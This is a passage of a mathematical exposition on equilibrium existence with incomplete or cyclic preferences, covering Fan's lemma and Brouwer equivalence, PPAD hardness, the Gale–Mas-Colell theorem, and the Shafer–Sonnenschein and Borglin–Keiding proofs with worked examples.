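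Border gives Harold Kuhn's 1968 proof of Sperner's lemma. In this proof, each small triangle is a room, and each side with labels 0 and 1 is a door. A room with all three labels has one door, a room with only the labels 0 and 1 has two, and every other room has none. Someone who enters from outside and never uses the same door twice must therefore either leave the large triangle again or stop in a room with all three labels. The number of outside doors is odd, because they all lie on the edge from corner 0 to corner 1, where the labels change an odd number of times. Each walk that leaves again uses two outside doors, so at least one walk must stop in a room with all three labels.

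### What a utility function saves

None of this is necessary for a player with a continuous utility function, which attains a maximum on any compact set, convex or not. A preference with open lower sections and no cycles also has a maximal element on any such set. If it had none, the lower sections would cover X, and by compactness the lower sections of finitely many options y_1, …, y_k would also cover X. Each y_i would lie in one of these, so the player would prefer some other option on the list to y_i. Because the list is finite, moving repeatedly to a preferred option would eventually lead back to an earlier one, which would make a cycle.

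This argument needs open lower sections. Suppose that, at each point of a circle, a person prefers only the point reached by rotating through a fixed angle that is an irrational fraction of a full turn. The circle is compact, and the preference is lower semicontinuous and has no cycles, because repeated rotations never return to an earlier point. But no point is maximal.

### Equivalence with Brouwer's theorem

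If cycles are possible, even one player requires the full strength of Brouwer's theorem. Let f be any continuous function from a non-empty, compact, convex set X to itself, and suppose that a person prefers y to x when

(y − x)·(f(x) − x) > 0.

The dot denotes the inner product, which is positive when the step from x to y makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the step from x to f(x). The person at x therefore prefers every such y in X to x.

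This preference satisfies all the assumptions, including Fan's. P(x) is the part of X strictly on one side of a hyperplane through x, so it is convex and does not contain x. The graph is open because the left-hand side is continuous in x and y.

If f(x) = x, the left-hand side is zero for every y, so P(x) is empty. If f(x) differs from x, then f(x) belongs to P(x), because setting y = f(x) makes the left-hand side the squared distance between f(x) and x, which is positive. The maximal elements are therefore exactly the fixed points of f, and Fan's lemma implies Brouwer's theorem. Since Brouwer's theorem and Michael's together imply the maximal-element theorem for lower semicontinuous preferences, each of these results about maximal elements in Euclidean space is as strong as Brouwer's theorem.

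For example, let X be a solid disc and let f rotate it by a quarter turn. At the rightmost point the decision-maker prefers the top point, at the top point they prefer the leftmost point, and so on around a cycle of four. The centre is the only maximal element. On the boundary circle alone, the same preference has no maximal element, just as the rotation has no fixed point.

Border uses a preference of this form to prove a theorem of Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia on inequalities, with a general continuous function in place of f(x) − x. Border and Carbone also give a version based on distance, in which the person prefers y to x when y is closer to f(x) than x is. The maximal elements are again the fixed points of f. If f takes some points outside X, the maximal elements are instead the points x such that no point of X is closer to f(x) than x is, and at least one such point always exists.

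### Finding a maximal element

The proofs above show that a maximal element exists but give no efficient method for finding one. On an interval such as [0, 1], repeated halving narrows the search. If all the options better than 1/2 are greater than 1/2, the argument with U and D, applied to [1/2, 1], shows that this half contains a maximal element. Twenty halvings leave an interval about one-millionth as long as the original.

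In more than one dimension, moving to better options can lead away from a maximal element. Suppose that f fixes the centre of a disc and moves every other point slightly around the centre and slightly outwards, except near the rim, where it keeps the points inside the disc. The centre is the only maximal element, but it is not a better option than the points near it, so moving to better options leads away from it. One can search a grid instead if f does not change too fast, but a grid with ten points per side has 10^50 points in 50 dimensions.

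Computer scientists measure the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) defines it through Brouwer's theorem. A problem belongs to PPAD if a solution always exists and an efficient procedure can translate the problem into finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise-linear function from a cube to itself. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most like a power of the input's length. An equivalent definition, in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026), resembles the walk through Sperner's rooms. We know one end of a path and have short programs that compute the next and previous points, and we must find another end. The path can be exponentially long, so following it may take too much time.

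A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every other problem in the class reduces to it. An efficient algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem could therefore be used to solve all of them efficiently. Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player finite game with rational payoffs is also PPAD-complete.

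With three players, an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that finding one exactly is complete for the class FIXP, which concerns exact fixed points of functions that may involve multiplication and division. A profile can nearly satisfy the equilibrium condition without being close to an equilibrium, so approximation has two meanings here. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* describes a game with a profile at distance 1 from the only equilibrium, even though no player can gain more than a small amount δ by switching.

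With the preference built from f, a single player faces this difficulty too. To compare y with x, we only need to compute f(x) and an inner product. Suppose an algorithm finds an x at which (y − x)·(f(x) − x) is at most ε for every y in X. Taking y = f(x) shows that the squared distance between x and f(x) is at most ε, so x is an approximate fixed point. Finding an approximately maximal element is therefore at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, even for preferences that are convex and have an open graph. By contrast, a single player who maximises expected utility only has to compare the pure strategies one by one. Linear programming also efficiently finds a maximal lottery for SSB preferences, which can be cyclic.

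The complexity of finding a Kakutani fixed point depends on how a computer receives the sets F(x). An early formulation listed the corners of each set, which is impractical for most games. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022), in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, instead use a program that takes a point z and either reports that z is approximately in F(x) or returns a plane that approximately separates z from F(x). They assume that each F(x) contains a ball of some fixed size and moves by at most a constant times the change in x. With this formulation, finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point is PPAD-complete. To show that the problem is in PPAD, they label each x by the direction from x to the nearest point of F(x) and apply Sperner's lemma.

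Best replies often jump, which violates this assumption about movement. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore change the utilities slightly to give each player a single best reply that moves at a limited speed. In matching pennies, with the strategies rescaled to run from −1 to 1 as before, Row wins with probability (1 + xz)/2. If we subtract z²/100, Row's best reply becomes z = 25x, capped at −1 and 1, instead of jumping from −1 to 1 at x = 0. Following this new reply lowers Row's probability of winning by at most 0.01.

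Papadimitriou and colleagues used this method to show that finding approximate equilibria of concave games is in PPAD. In a concave game, each player has a convex set of strategies and a utility that is concave in their own strategy, so a mix of two strategies gives at least the average of their utilities. The problem remains PPAD-hard even when the utilities are strongly concave polynomials of low degree and the only constraints on a strategy are upper and lower limits on each coordinate. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) extends the hardness to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends a strategy to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. Linear programming finds these equilibria efficiently in finite games given by a payoff table, but approximating one is PPAD-complete in games where the strategy sets are polytopes.

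Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since one can check a proposed solution quickly. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main evidence for hardness, which comes from cryptography. The first such result, in 2015, relied on a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can learn how they work. Later results use more standard assumptions. One assumes that it is hard to solve linear equations with small random errors (known as learning with errors) and hard to speed up a long series of squarings. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squaring assumption with one about computations that use limited memory. A 2026 result by Arka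 Rai Choudhuri relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem, finding a short whole-number solution to a system of linear equations.

Batziou and colleagues point out that these results also apply to a smaller class, UEOPL, which is meant to capture problems with a unique solution. The evidence for hardness therefore does not depend on a problem having many solutions.

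## The Gale and Mas-Colell theorem for several players

The simplest way to extend the maximal-element theorem to several players fails because it applies the theorem to the product P_1(x) × … × P_n(x), the set of profiles made up of one better reply for each player. This product is empty whenever at least one player has no better reply, but an equilibrium requires that no player has one. In matching pennies, for example, the product is empty at p = 0.9 and q = 1/2 because Row has no better reply, but Column has one, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

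Gale and Mas-Colell solved the problem with a theorem that keeps the players' correspondences separate. In its corrected form it reads:

*Let X_1, …, X_n be non-empty, compact, convex subsets of Euclidean space, and let X be their product. For each i, let φ_i be a lower semicontinuous correspondence from X to X_i whose values are convex but may be empty. Then there is a point x in X such that, for every i, either x_i lies in φ_i(x) or φ_i(x) is empty.*

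Different players can satisfy different alternatives in the conclusion. For example, let X_1 = X_2 = [0, 1], let φ_1(x) = {x_2}, and let φ_2(x) be the set of numbers in [0, 1] greater than x_2. Since x_2 is never in φ_2(x), the conclusion holds for player 2 only where φ_2(x) is empty, which means x_2 = 1. Since φ_1(x) is never empty, the conclusion holds for player 1 only where x_1 = x_2. The only point that satisfies both conditions is (1, 1).

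The theorem has two earlier results as special cases. If no φ_i ever has an empty value, x is a fixed point of the product of the correspondences. If n = 1 and x never lies in φ_1(x), then φ_1(x) is empty for some x, so a single decision-maker has a maximal element.

### The proof

1. *Find where φ_i is non-empty.* Let U_i be the set of points x at which φ_i(x) is non-empty. This set is open because φ_i is lower semicontinuous.
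2. *Choose a selection there.* On U_i, the correspondence φ_i is lower semicontinuous and has non-empty convex values. Michael's theorem gives a continuous function f_i from U_i to X_i with f_i(x) in φ_i(x) for every x in U_i.
3. *Extend the selection to all of X.* Let F_i(x) = {f_i(x)} if x is in U_i, and let F_i(x) = X_i if it is not.
4. *Check that F_i is upper semicontinuous.* Let V be an open subset of X_i. We need the points at which F_i(x) lies inside V to form an open set. If V = X_i, they are all the points of X. If V is smaller, they are the points of U_i at which f_i(x) is in V. These form an open subset of U_i because f_i is continuous, and an open subset of X because U_i is itself open.
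5. *Apply Kakutani's theorem.* Let F(x) = F_1(x) × … × F_n(x). Each F_i(x) is either a single point or the whole of X_i, so it is non-empty, convex and closed. Since F_i is upper semicontinuous and X_i is compact, F_i has a closed graph, and so does F. Kakutani's theorem gives a point x that lies in F(x), which means that x_i lies in F_i(x) for every i.
6. *Interpret the fixed point.* If x is in U_i, then x_i = f_i(x), so x_i lies in φ_i(x). If x is not in U_i, then φ_i(x) is empty.

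Florenzano describes the proof as short and elementary if one assumes Michael's theorem, but proving that theorem is most of the work.

### Nash equilibrium

To apply the theorem to a game, let φ_i(x) = co P_i(x), the convex hull of player i's better replies. The result is:

*Suppose that finitely many players each have a non-empty, compact, convex set of strategies X_i in Euclidean space, that each P_i is lower semicontinuous, and that x_i never lies in co P_i(x). Then the game has a Nash equilibrium.*

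Taking convex hulls preserves lower semicontinuity, so the theorem applies to co P_i. It gives a profile x such that, for every player i, either x_i lies in co P_i(x) or co P_i(x) is empty. We have assumed that x_i never lies in co P_i(x), so co P_i(x) is empty for every i. Then P_i(x) is also empty for every i, so no player has a better reply at x.

Each assumption has a definite place in the proof.

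| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
| --- | --- |
| P_i is lower semicontinuous | Steps 1 and 2, applied to co P_i |
| x_i is never in co P_i(x) | After step 6, to leave only the case where co P_i(x) is empty |
| X_i is compact | Step 5 |
| X_i is convex | Step 5, for the set X and for the values F_i(x) = X_i; also to keep co P_i(x) inside X_i |
| X_i lies in Euclidean space | Step 2, because co P_i(x) may not be closed |
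| There are finitely many players | Step 5, to keep X in Euclidean space |

The proof never compares a better reply with one that is better still, so it does not need transitivity. It also treats a player who is indifferent between two strategies the same as one who cannot compare them. P_i(x) can depend on the whole profile, so other players' choices can change player i's preferences over her own strategies. Florenzano counts allowing this among the main advantages of stating assumptions about preference correspondences instead of rankings.

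For a finite game in Nash's sense, P_i inherits an open graph and convexity from player i's preference over lotteries. A finite game therefore has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's preference over lotteries has an open graph and no lottery lies in the convex hull of the lotteries preferred to it. Expected-utility preferences meet both conditions, so Nash's theorem is a special case of this result.

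Lower semicontinuity over lotteries is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In the earlier two-by-two game without an equilibrium, player 1's better replies jump at q = 1, so they have no continuous selection and step 2 fails.

### A game with two criteria

The following game has a player with incomplete preferences and is small enough that we can write out every object in the proof. Player 1 chooses T or B and judges the result by two criteria. Player 2 chooses L or R and maximises expected payoff. Each cell gives player 1's two values in brackets, followed by player 2's payoff.

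| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | (2, 1); 0 | (−1, −2); 1 |
| B | (0, 0); 1 | (0, 0); 0 |

Let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. Against q, playing T is worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on the first criterion and q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2 on the second. Since B is worth nothing on either, the mixed strategy p is worth

(p(3q − 1), p(3q − 2)).

Player 1 prefers a change only if both numbers rise. If q is above 2/3, both 3q − 1 and 3q − 2 are positive, so she prefers every higher p. If q is below 1/3, both are negative, so she prefers every lower p. If q is between 1/3 and 2/3 inclusive, no change in p raises both numbers, so she has no better reply.

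Player 2 receives 1 at TR and at BL, which gives an expected payoff of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

He prefers a higher q when p is below 1/2 and a lower q when p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2 his payoff is 1/2 whatever he does.

Both better-reply correspondences have convex values and open graphs, because they come from strict inequalities between continuous functions. Neither player prefers a strategy to itself. The theorem therefore applies.

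Draw the profiles as a square with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. U_1, where player 1 has a better reply, consists of two separate pieces:

- the points with q > 2/3 and p < 1, which form the top third of the square without its right-hand edge;
- the points with q < 1/3 and p > 0, which form the bottom third without its left-hand edge.

The missing edges are the places where player 1 would like to move p further but cannot. U_2 also has two pieces:

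- the points with p < 1/2 and q < 1, which form the left half without its top edge;
- the points with p > 1/2 and q > 0, which form the right half without its bottom edge.

For the selections, let each player move halfway to their preferred end of the interval [0, 1]. On U_1, this gives f_1 = (1 + p)/2 when q is above 2/3 and f_1 = p/2 when q is below 1/3. On U_2, it gives f_2 = (1 + q)/2 when p is below 1/2 and f_2 = q/2 when p is above 1/2. Both functions are continuous because the formula changes only between disjoint open pieces. For each player i, F_i is the whole interval [0, 1] outside U_i.

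| (p, q) | F_1 | F_2 | Is (p, q) a fixed point? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.8) | {0.6} | {0.9} | No, both players move |
| (0.2, 0.5) | [0, 1] | {0.75} | No, player 2 moves |
| (1, 0.8) | [0, 1] | {0.4} | No, player 2 moves |
| (0.5, 0.8) | {0.75} | [0, 1] | No, player 1 moves |
| (0.5, 0.4) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Yes |

A fixed point must lie outside both U_1 and U_2. The points outside U_2 are those with p = 1/2, those on the top edge (q = 1) with p < 1/2, and those on the bottom edge (q = 0) with p > 1/2. Player 1 wants a higher p on that part of the top edge and a lower p on that part of the bottom edge, so only the points with p = 1/2 remain. At those points, she has no better reply exactly when 1/3 ≤ q ≤ 2/3, so the equilibria are the points with p = 1/2 and q in this range.

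At most of these equilibria, player 1 mixes between strategies that she cannot compare. At q = 1/2, for example, T is worth (0.5, −0.5) and B is worth (0, 0). An expected-utility player would mix only if T and B were worth the same, which in a game like this one happens at a single value of q. Because player 1's preference is incomplete, she can mix at any q in an interval.

The interval includes its endpoints because player 1 requires a strict gain on both criteria. At q = 2/3, T is worth (1, 0), so raising p improves the first criterion and leaves the second unchanged. If she instead accepted any change that raised one criterion without lowering the other, she would want a higher p at q = 2/3 but not at any q just below it, so U_1 would not be open and P_1 would not be lower semicontinuous. The game would still have equilibria, at p = 1/2 with q strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, but the theorem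 would no longer guarantee them.

### Players with no better reply

If player i has no better reply at x, then F_i(x) is the whole of X_i, so player i's fixed-point condition, that x_i lies in F_i(x), holds automatically. If no player has a better reply at x, all the conditions hold and x is an equilibrium.

The fixed points of F are exactly the equilibria. At an equilibrium, F(x) is all of X and so contains x. Conversely, a fixed point in U_i would have x_i = f_i(x) in co P_i(x), which is impossible. The choice of selections therefore changes F but not its fixed points. In the game with two criteria, for example, the fixed points would be the same segment if the players moved a tenth of the way instead of halfway.

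In geometric terms, the result is that the open sets U_1, …, U_n never cover X. The equilibria are the points they leave uncovered, so the set of equilibria is compact. The earlier proof with the sets U and D was the case of a single decision-maker on an interval.

If we set F_i(x) = {x_i} outside U_i, so that a player with no better reply stays put, upper semicontinuity can fail. In the game with p fixed at 0.2, player 1's selection is 0.6 whenever q is above 2/3, but it would jump to 0.2 at q = 2/3. Letting F_1 be the whole interval at q = 2/3 avoids this, because the interval contains 0.6 and the limit of any other selection we might have chosen.

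Staying put does work if the player's moves shrink to nothing near the edge of U_i. Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of X outside U_i, or 1 if that distance is greater than 1 or if U_i is all of X. On U_i, define

g_i(x) = x_i + d_i(x)(f_i(x) − x_i),

and let g_i(x) = x_i elsewhere. The value g_i(x) is a weighted average of x_i and f_i(x), so it stays in X_i. It is also continuous on all of X, because X_i is bounded and d_i(x) goes to zero as x approaches the edge of U_i.

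Brouwer's theorem then gives a profile x with g_i(x) = x_i for every i. If x is in U_i, then d_i(x) is positive, so f_i(x) = x_i and x_i lies in φ_i(x). Otherwise φ_i(x) is empty. This proves the Gale and Mas-Colell theorem from Brouwer's and Michael's theorems, without Kakutani's.

At the profile (0.2, 0.8), the nearest point outside U_1 is directly below, on the line q = 2/3, so d_1 = 0.8 − 2/3, or about 0.13. The nearest point outside U_2 is on the top edge, so d_2 = 0.2. Player 1 moves about 0.13 of the way from 0.2 to 0.6, and player 2 moves 0.2 of the way from 0.8 to 0.9. The new profile is about (0.25, 0.82).

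These functions resemble the one in Nash's 1951 proof, with the distance to the edge of U_i in place of the gain in payoff.

### Open graphs and the 1979 correction

Gale and Mas-Colell developed the theorem for markets, as a simpler alternative to the arguments in Mas-Colell's 1974 paper. Their article, including the market application, is seven pages long.

Many earlier proofs of market equilibrium worked with demand, the set of baskets a consumer would choose at given prices. Florenzano explains that those proofs used completeness and transitivity, together with convexity, to show that excess demand, the difference between demand and supply, had convex values. Without an ordering, this step can fail, just as a player's set of undominated strategies can fail to be convex. In their 1975 theorem, Gale and Mas-Colell avoid the step by treating the market as a game in which everyone chooses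 at once, as Arrow and Debreu had done in 1954. Gale's 1955 lemma about excess demand had helped draw economists away from that approach.

The 1975 version of the theorem assumed that each φ_i has an open graph. Gale and Mas-Colell's two-page note *Corrections to an equilibrium existence theorem for a general model* (1979) replaced this assumption with lower semicontinuity. Khan and Uyanık (2020), in *The Yannelis-Prabhakar Theorem on Upper Semi-Continuous Selections in Paracompact Spaces*, quote the note's remark that "the proof needs no modification". The proof carries over because Michael's theorem and Step 1 require only lower semicontinuity, and the later steps use only the openness of U_i and the continuity of f_i.

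The original proof still works for the corrected statement because it uses Michael's theorem. If φ_i has an open graph, it also has open lower sections, so the simpler method of averaging chosen points with continuous weights gives a selection on U_i. A proof based on that method would have been enough for the 1975 statement but would have needed a new argument for the corrected one.

The difference between the two assumptions matters for markets, where Gale and Mas-Colell used an augmented preference. Under this preference, a consumer who prefers basket z to basket x also prefers every other basket on the segment from x to z to x. So a consumer who prefers some basket to x also prefers baskets arbitrarily close to x. Augmentation doesn't change the maximal elements, because it adds no preferred baskets when none is preferred to x.

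An augmented preference may not have an open graph even when the original preference does. Suppose a consumer can have between 0 and 1 unit of each of two goods, and prefers z to x when z contains over half a unit more of the first good than x does. This preference has an open graph. At x = (0, 0) the consumer prefers (1, 0), so the augmented preference also ranks (0.25, 0) above x. Now change x to (0, ε) for any ε > 0, however small. The line from x through (0.25, 0) leaves the set of possible baskets at (0.25, 0), because continuing would require a negative amount of the second good. No possible basket on this line has over half a unit more of the first good than x, so the augmented preference no longer ranks (0.25, 0) above x.

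The augmented preference is still lower semicontinuous in this example. The basket (0.25, 0.75ε) lies a quarter of the way from (0, ε) to (1, 0), so it is better than (0, ε) under the augmented preference, and it is close to (0.25, 0). The same argument works in general. If z is better than x, then for every x′ near x some z′ near z is better than x′. The point a given fraction of the way from x′ to z′ is then close to the point the same fraction of the way from x to z.

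### Yannelis's dissertation

Nicholas Yannelis applied these methods to finite games in the second chapter of a 1983 dissertation at the University of Rochester, *Solution Concepts in Economic Theory*. According to Khan and Uyanık, the chapter follows Gale and Mas-Colell in using Michael's theorem. It states a fixed-point theorem and uses it to prove that a finite game in normal form has a Nash equilibrium when the players' preferences are not ordered. The normal form of a game lists the players, their strategies and their preferences over the results. The chapter then applies similar tools to consumer demand and to Gale's lemma about excess demand. Khan knew the work at first hand, since Yannelis's curriculum vitae (2024) lists him as an external adviser.

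Shafer and Sonnenschein had already proved existence for such games in 1975, assuming an open graph, so the chapter's proof was not the first. Khan and Uyanık value the chapter more for bringing the mathematical tools into economics than for its results. It was also a side topic in the dissertation, which mostly concerns economies with very large numbers of agents.

Yannelis and Prabhakar's 1983 article presented the material for abstract economies instead of games, and allowed infinitely many commodities and a countably infinite number of agents. Khan and Uyanık credit the chapter and the article with weakening the continuity assumption on preferences from an open graph to open lower sections, or to lower semicontinuity in finite dimensions.

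The restriction to finite dimensions comes from the selection step. In *A convex-valued selection theorem with a non-separable Banach space*, Gourdel and Mâagli (2016) prove a version of Michael's theorem for any Banach space, but they too require the values to be closed or finite-dimensional. When the set of strategies is infinite-dimensional, a set of better replies is often neither closed nor finite-dimensional.

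The version of Michael's theorem that Yannelis and Prabhakar cite also allows convex values with an interior point. This does not help with compact strategy sets in an infinite-dimensional Banach space, because such sets have no interior points. Open lower sections avoid the problem because the averaging construction works in any dimension.

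## Two proofs that avoid continuous selections

The hardest part of the Gale and Mas-Colell proof is Michael's selection theorem, which two other proofs from the same years avoid. Shafer and Sonnenschein returned to maximisation by giving each player an artificial score. Borglin and Keiding (1976), in *Existence of equilibrium actions and of equilibrium*, merged the players into one decision-maker.

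### Scoring better replies by distance

Shafer and Sonnenschein assume that each P_i has an open graph. As before, strategy sets are non-empty, compact and convex in Euclidean space, and x_i never lies in co P_i(x), a condition Campbell calls quasi-convexity.

Let u_i(x, y) be the distance from the pair (x, y) to the nearest pair (x′, y′) for which y′ is not in P_i(x′). Such pairs exist because x_i is never in P_i(x). The function u_i is continuous because the distance to a set is continuous. It is zero when y is not in P_i(x), and positive when y is in P_i(x) because the graph of P_i is open.

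1. *Maximise the score.* Let K_i(x) be the set of strategies y in X_i with the highest value of u_i(x, y). It is non-empty because u_i is continuous and X_i is compact. It has a closed graph for the same reason that Nash's best replies do.
2. *Take convex hulls.* The correspondence co K_i also has a closed graph. In n dimensions, every point of a convex hull is an average of at most n + 1 points of the original set (Carathéodory's theorem). Given a convergent sequence of such averages, we can pass to a subsequence along which the points and the weights all converge.
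3. *Apply Kakutani's theorem* to the product of the sets co K_i(x). It gives a profile x with x_i in co K_i(x) for every i.
4. *Rule out better replies.* Suppose player i had a better reply at x. The highest score would then be positive, so every strategy in K_i(x) would be a better reply. Therefore x_i would lie in co P_i(x), which we have excluded.

So x is a Nash equilibrium. If a player has no better reply at x, all of that player's strategies score zero, so K_i(x) = X_i and the fixed-point condition holds automatically for that player, as in the selection proof.

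In the game with two criteria, player 1 prefers a higher p when q is above 2/3. The score of a strategy y above p is then the smaller of two distances out of the graph. Lowering q to 2/3 gives a distance of q − 2/3, and moving p and y towards each other until they meet gives (y − p)/√2. At (0.2, 0.8) the first distance is about 0.13, and the second is at least as large for every y from about 0.39 upwards, so K_1 is roughly [0.39, 1]. As q falls towards 2/3, this interval grows towards [0.2, 1], and at q = 2/3 it jumps to [0, 1]. A closed graph allows this jump because the larger set appears at the limit.

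### Why the score is not a utility function

At (0.2, 0.8), the strategies 0.5 and 1 have the same score, although player 1 strictly prefers 1 to 0.5. The score also depends on her current strategy. Against q = 0.8, the strategy 0.5 scores about 0.13 if she is playing 0.2, and zero if she is playing 0.6. A utility function would give 0.5 the same value in both cases.

The score can even differ between strategies when an expected-utility player is indifferent between them. Suppose a single player has pure strategies A, B and C, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and wants only to minimise the probability of C. If the current strategy is C, then A and B each score about 0.65, while their equal mixture scores about 0.61. The mixture scores lower because the straight path from it to C is shorter than the path along an edge from A or B, for the same gain in the probability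 of C. So K_i(C) contains A and B but no mixture of the two. The proof therefore needs the convex hull in step 2 even when every P_i(x) is convex.

The score can be any continuous function that is positive on the graph and zero elsewhere, not just distance, as in Rim and Kim's *A Fixed Point Theorem and Existence of Equilibrium for Abstract Economies* (1992). For such a function to exist, the graph must be open. If a person always wants to move exactly halfway from x to 1, the graph is a line with no interior, so the score is zero everywhere. Every point is then a fixed point, and finding one doesn't show that an equilibrium exists.

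The argument also has to treat the players one at a time. Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer derive a version of the theorem from the product of the sets co P_i(x), and assume only that at each profile some player i has x_i outside co P_i(x). This assumption is too weak, because the condition has to hold for every player. Suppose player 1 is indifferent between all strategies, and player 2, who chooses from [0, 1], prefers every number more than 1/4 away from the current one. Player 1 meets the condition at every profile, but player 2 always wants to move, so there is no equilibrium.

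### Abstract economies

Shafer and Sonnenschein stated their theorem for abstract economies, where the others' choices can limit player i to a permitted set A_i(x). In equilibrium, every player's strategy is permitted and no player has a permitted strategy that is a better reply. A game is the special case in which A_i(x) is always all of X_i.

For example, two farms share a tank that holds one unit of water, and each wants as much as it can get. If farm 2 takes x_2, farm 1 can take anything from 0 to 1 − x_2. The equilibria are all the divisions that use up the water. At (0.4, 0.6) both farms would prefer more water, so neither P_i(x) is empty, but no larger amount is available to either.

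Economists wanted this generality for markets. A consumer's permitted set contains the baskets she can afford at the current prices. An extra player chooses the prices and prefers those at which excess demand is worth more. At an equilibrium, consumers stay within their budgets, so excess demand is worth at most zero. The price player can't raise this value by changing prices, so the same excess demand is worth at most zero at any other prices too, including those at which only one good costs anything. Demand therefore does not exceed supply for any good.

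The proof is nearly the same, except that the score is maximised over A_i(x) instead of X_i. The theorem assumes that each A_i is continuous (both upper and lower semicontinuous) with non-empty, closed, convex values. Since A_i(x) is convex, it contains co K_i(x), so the fixed point is permitted. If some player had a permitted better reply there, step 4 would give the same contradiction.

Both halves of the continuity assumption matter. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0, 1], and player 1 prefers larger numbers.

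- Suppose player 1 may choose freely when y = 0 but must choose 0 otherwise, and player 2 wants y to be close to x. If y = 0, player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 wants to follow. If y is positive, player 1 must choose 0, and player 2 wants to return to 0. The permitted set is upper but not lower semicontinuous, and there is no equilibrium.
- Suppose instead that player 1 may choose freely when y is positive but must choose 0 when y = 0, and player 2 wants y to be close to 1 − x. Now the permitted set is lower but not upper semicontinuous, and again there is no equilibrium.

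Yannelis and Prabhakar do not require A_i(x) to be closed, so their definition of equilibrium lets x_i lie on its boundary. For example, a player who prefers larger numbers and may choose any number in [0, 1) has no maximal choice. They count 1 as an equilibrium because it lies in the closure of [0, 1) and no number in [0, 1) is better. They also note that when each P_i(x) is open, an equilibrium in their sense leaves no better reply even in the closure of A_i(x).

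### One decision-maker in place of many

Borglin and Keiding find a single preference over profiles whose maximal elements are the equilibria, then use the one-player theorem to show that a maximal element exists. Ding, Kim and Tan (1994) set out the method in detail in *Equilibria of Generalized Games with L-Majorized Correspondences*.

The combined decision-maker prefers a profile y to x when at least one player has a better reply at x and y_i is in P_i(x) for every such player i. The strategies that y gives to the other players can be anything. The set of these profiles, P(x), is empty exactly when no player has a better reply at x, so the maximal elements of P are the equilibria.

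But P need not be lower semicontinuous, because a small change in x can make another player want to move, which adds a condition on y. In the game with two criteria, only player 1 wants to move at (0.5, 0.8), so the combined decision-maker prefers every profile with p above 0.5, including (0.9, 0.3). At (0.49, 0.8), player 2 also wants to move, to a higher q. Every preferred profile then has q above 0.8, so none is close to (0.9, 0.3).

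Near (0.5, 0.8) we can avoid this by ignoring player 2. Let Q(p, q) contain every profile whose first coordinate is a better reply for player 1 at (p, q), whatever its second coordinate. Player 1 wants to move at every profile close to (0.5, 0.8), so Q contains P there, and Q does not change when p crosses 1/2.

Q is a majorant of P at (0.5, 0.8). Yannelis and Prabhakar define a majorant of P at x as a correspondence that contains P at every point near x and has open lower sections. They also require that no point z lie in the convex hull of the majorant's value at z. A correspondence is majorised if it has a majorant at every x where it is non-empty. Borglin and Keiding used a narrower class of majorants.

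### Putting the majorants together

A majorant works only near one profile, and different profiles may need majorants for different players. For a game with open lower sections, one majorant per player is enough. Let U_i be the open set of profiles at which player i has a better reply. Suppose there is no equilibrium. Then these sets cover X.

1. *Replace the open sets by closed ones.* Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the part of X outside U_i, or 1 if U_i is all of X. At each x, the largest of these distances is positive. It is also continuous, so on the compact set X it never falls below some positive number ε. Let C_i be the set of profiles with d_i(x) ≥ ε. Each C_i is closed and lies inside U_i, and together they cover X.
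2. *Combine the conditions.* Let Q(x) be the set of profiles y such that y_i is in co P_i(x) for every i with x in C_i.
3. *Check the one-player assumptions.* Q(x) is convex, and it is non-empty because each C_i lies inside U_i. Since x is in at least one C_i, and x_i is not in co P_i(x), x is not in Q(x). For open lower sections, suppose y is in Q(x). If x is outside a closed set C_i, so is every point near x, so a small move cannot add a condition. The finitely many conditions that already apply continue to hold, because co P_i has open lower sections.
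4. *Apply the one-player theorem.* It says that Q(x) is empty for some x, which contradicts step 3. So the game has an equilibrium.

The original combined preference failed because its conditions apply on open sets, and a point on the edge of an open set lies outside it. If the sets are closed instead, a small enough move away from x can remove conditions but not add any.

If each P_i has open lower sections, the one-player theorem follows from the KKM lemma, so this proof needs no continuous selection. The proof also works if each P_i is only lower semicontinuous and the strategy sets are in Euclidean space, but then the one-player theorem relies on Michael's selection theorem.

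Ding and colleagues prove the general result that every majorised correspondence on a compact convex set has a maximal element. They use compactness to choose finitely many majorants, then combine them in the same way. The result covers some preferences that are not lower semicontinuous. Suppose a person choosing from [0, 1] prefers 1 to 1/2 and has no other preferences. P is non-empty only at 1/2, so it is not lower semicontinuous, but the correspondence that maps x to (x, 1] is a majorant.

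Majorisation also helps with Shafer and Sonnenschein's method. Rim and Kim first enclose each player's better replies in a correspondence with an open graph, then score that correspondence instead of P_i. If the larger correspondence contains no permitted strategy at a given profile, neither does P_i.

### Infinite dimensions and infinitely many players

Yannelis and Prabhakar wanted a theorem for infinitely many commodities and countably many agents, and they explained why each earlier proof would not extend.

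Shafer and Sonnenschein's proof breaks at step 2. In infinite dimensions, there is no limit on how many points an average may need, and taking convex hulls can destroy upper semicontinuity. For an example, consider infinite sequences of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Let S contain the zero sequence and the sequences

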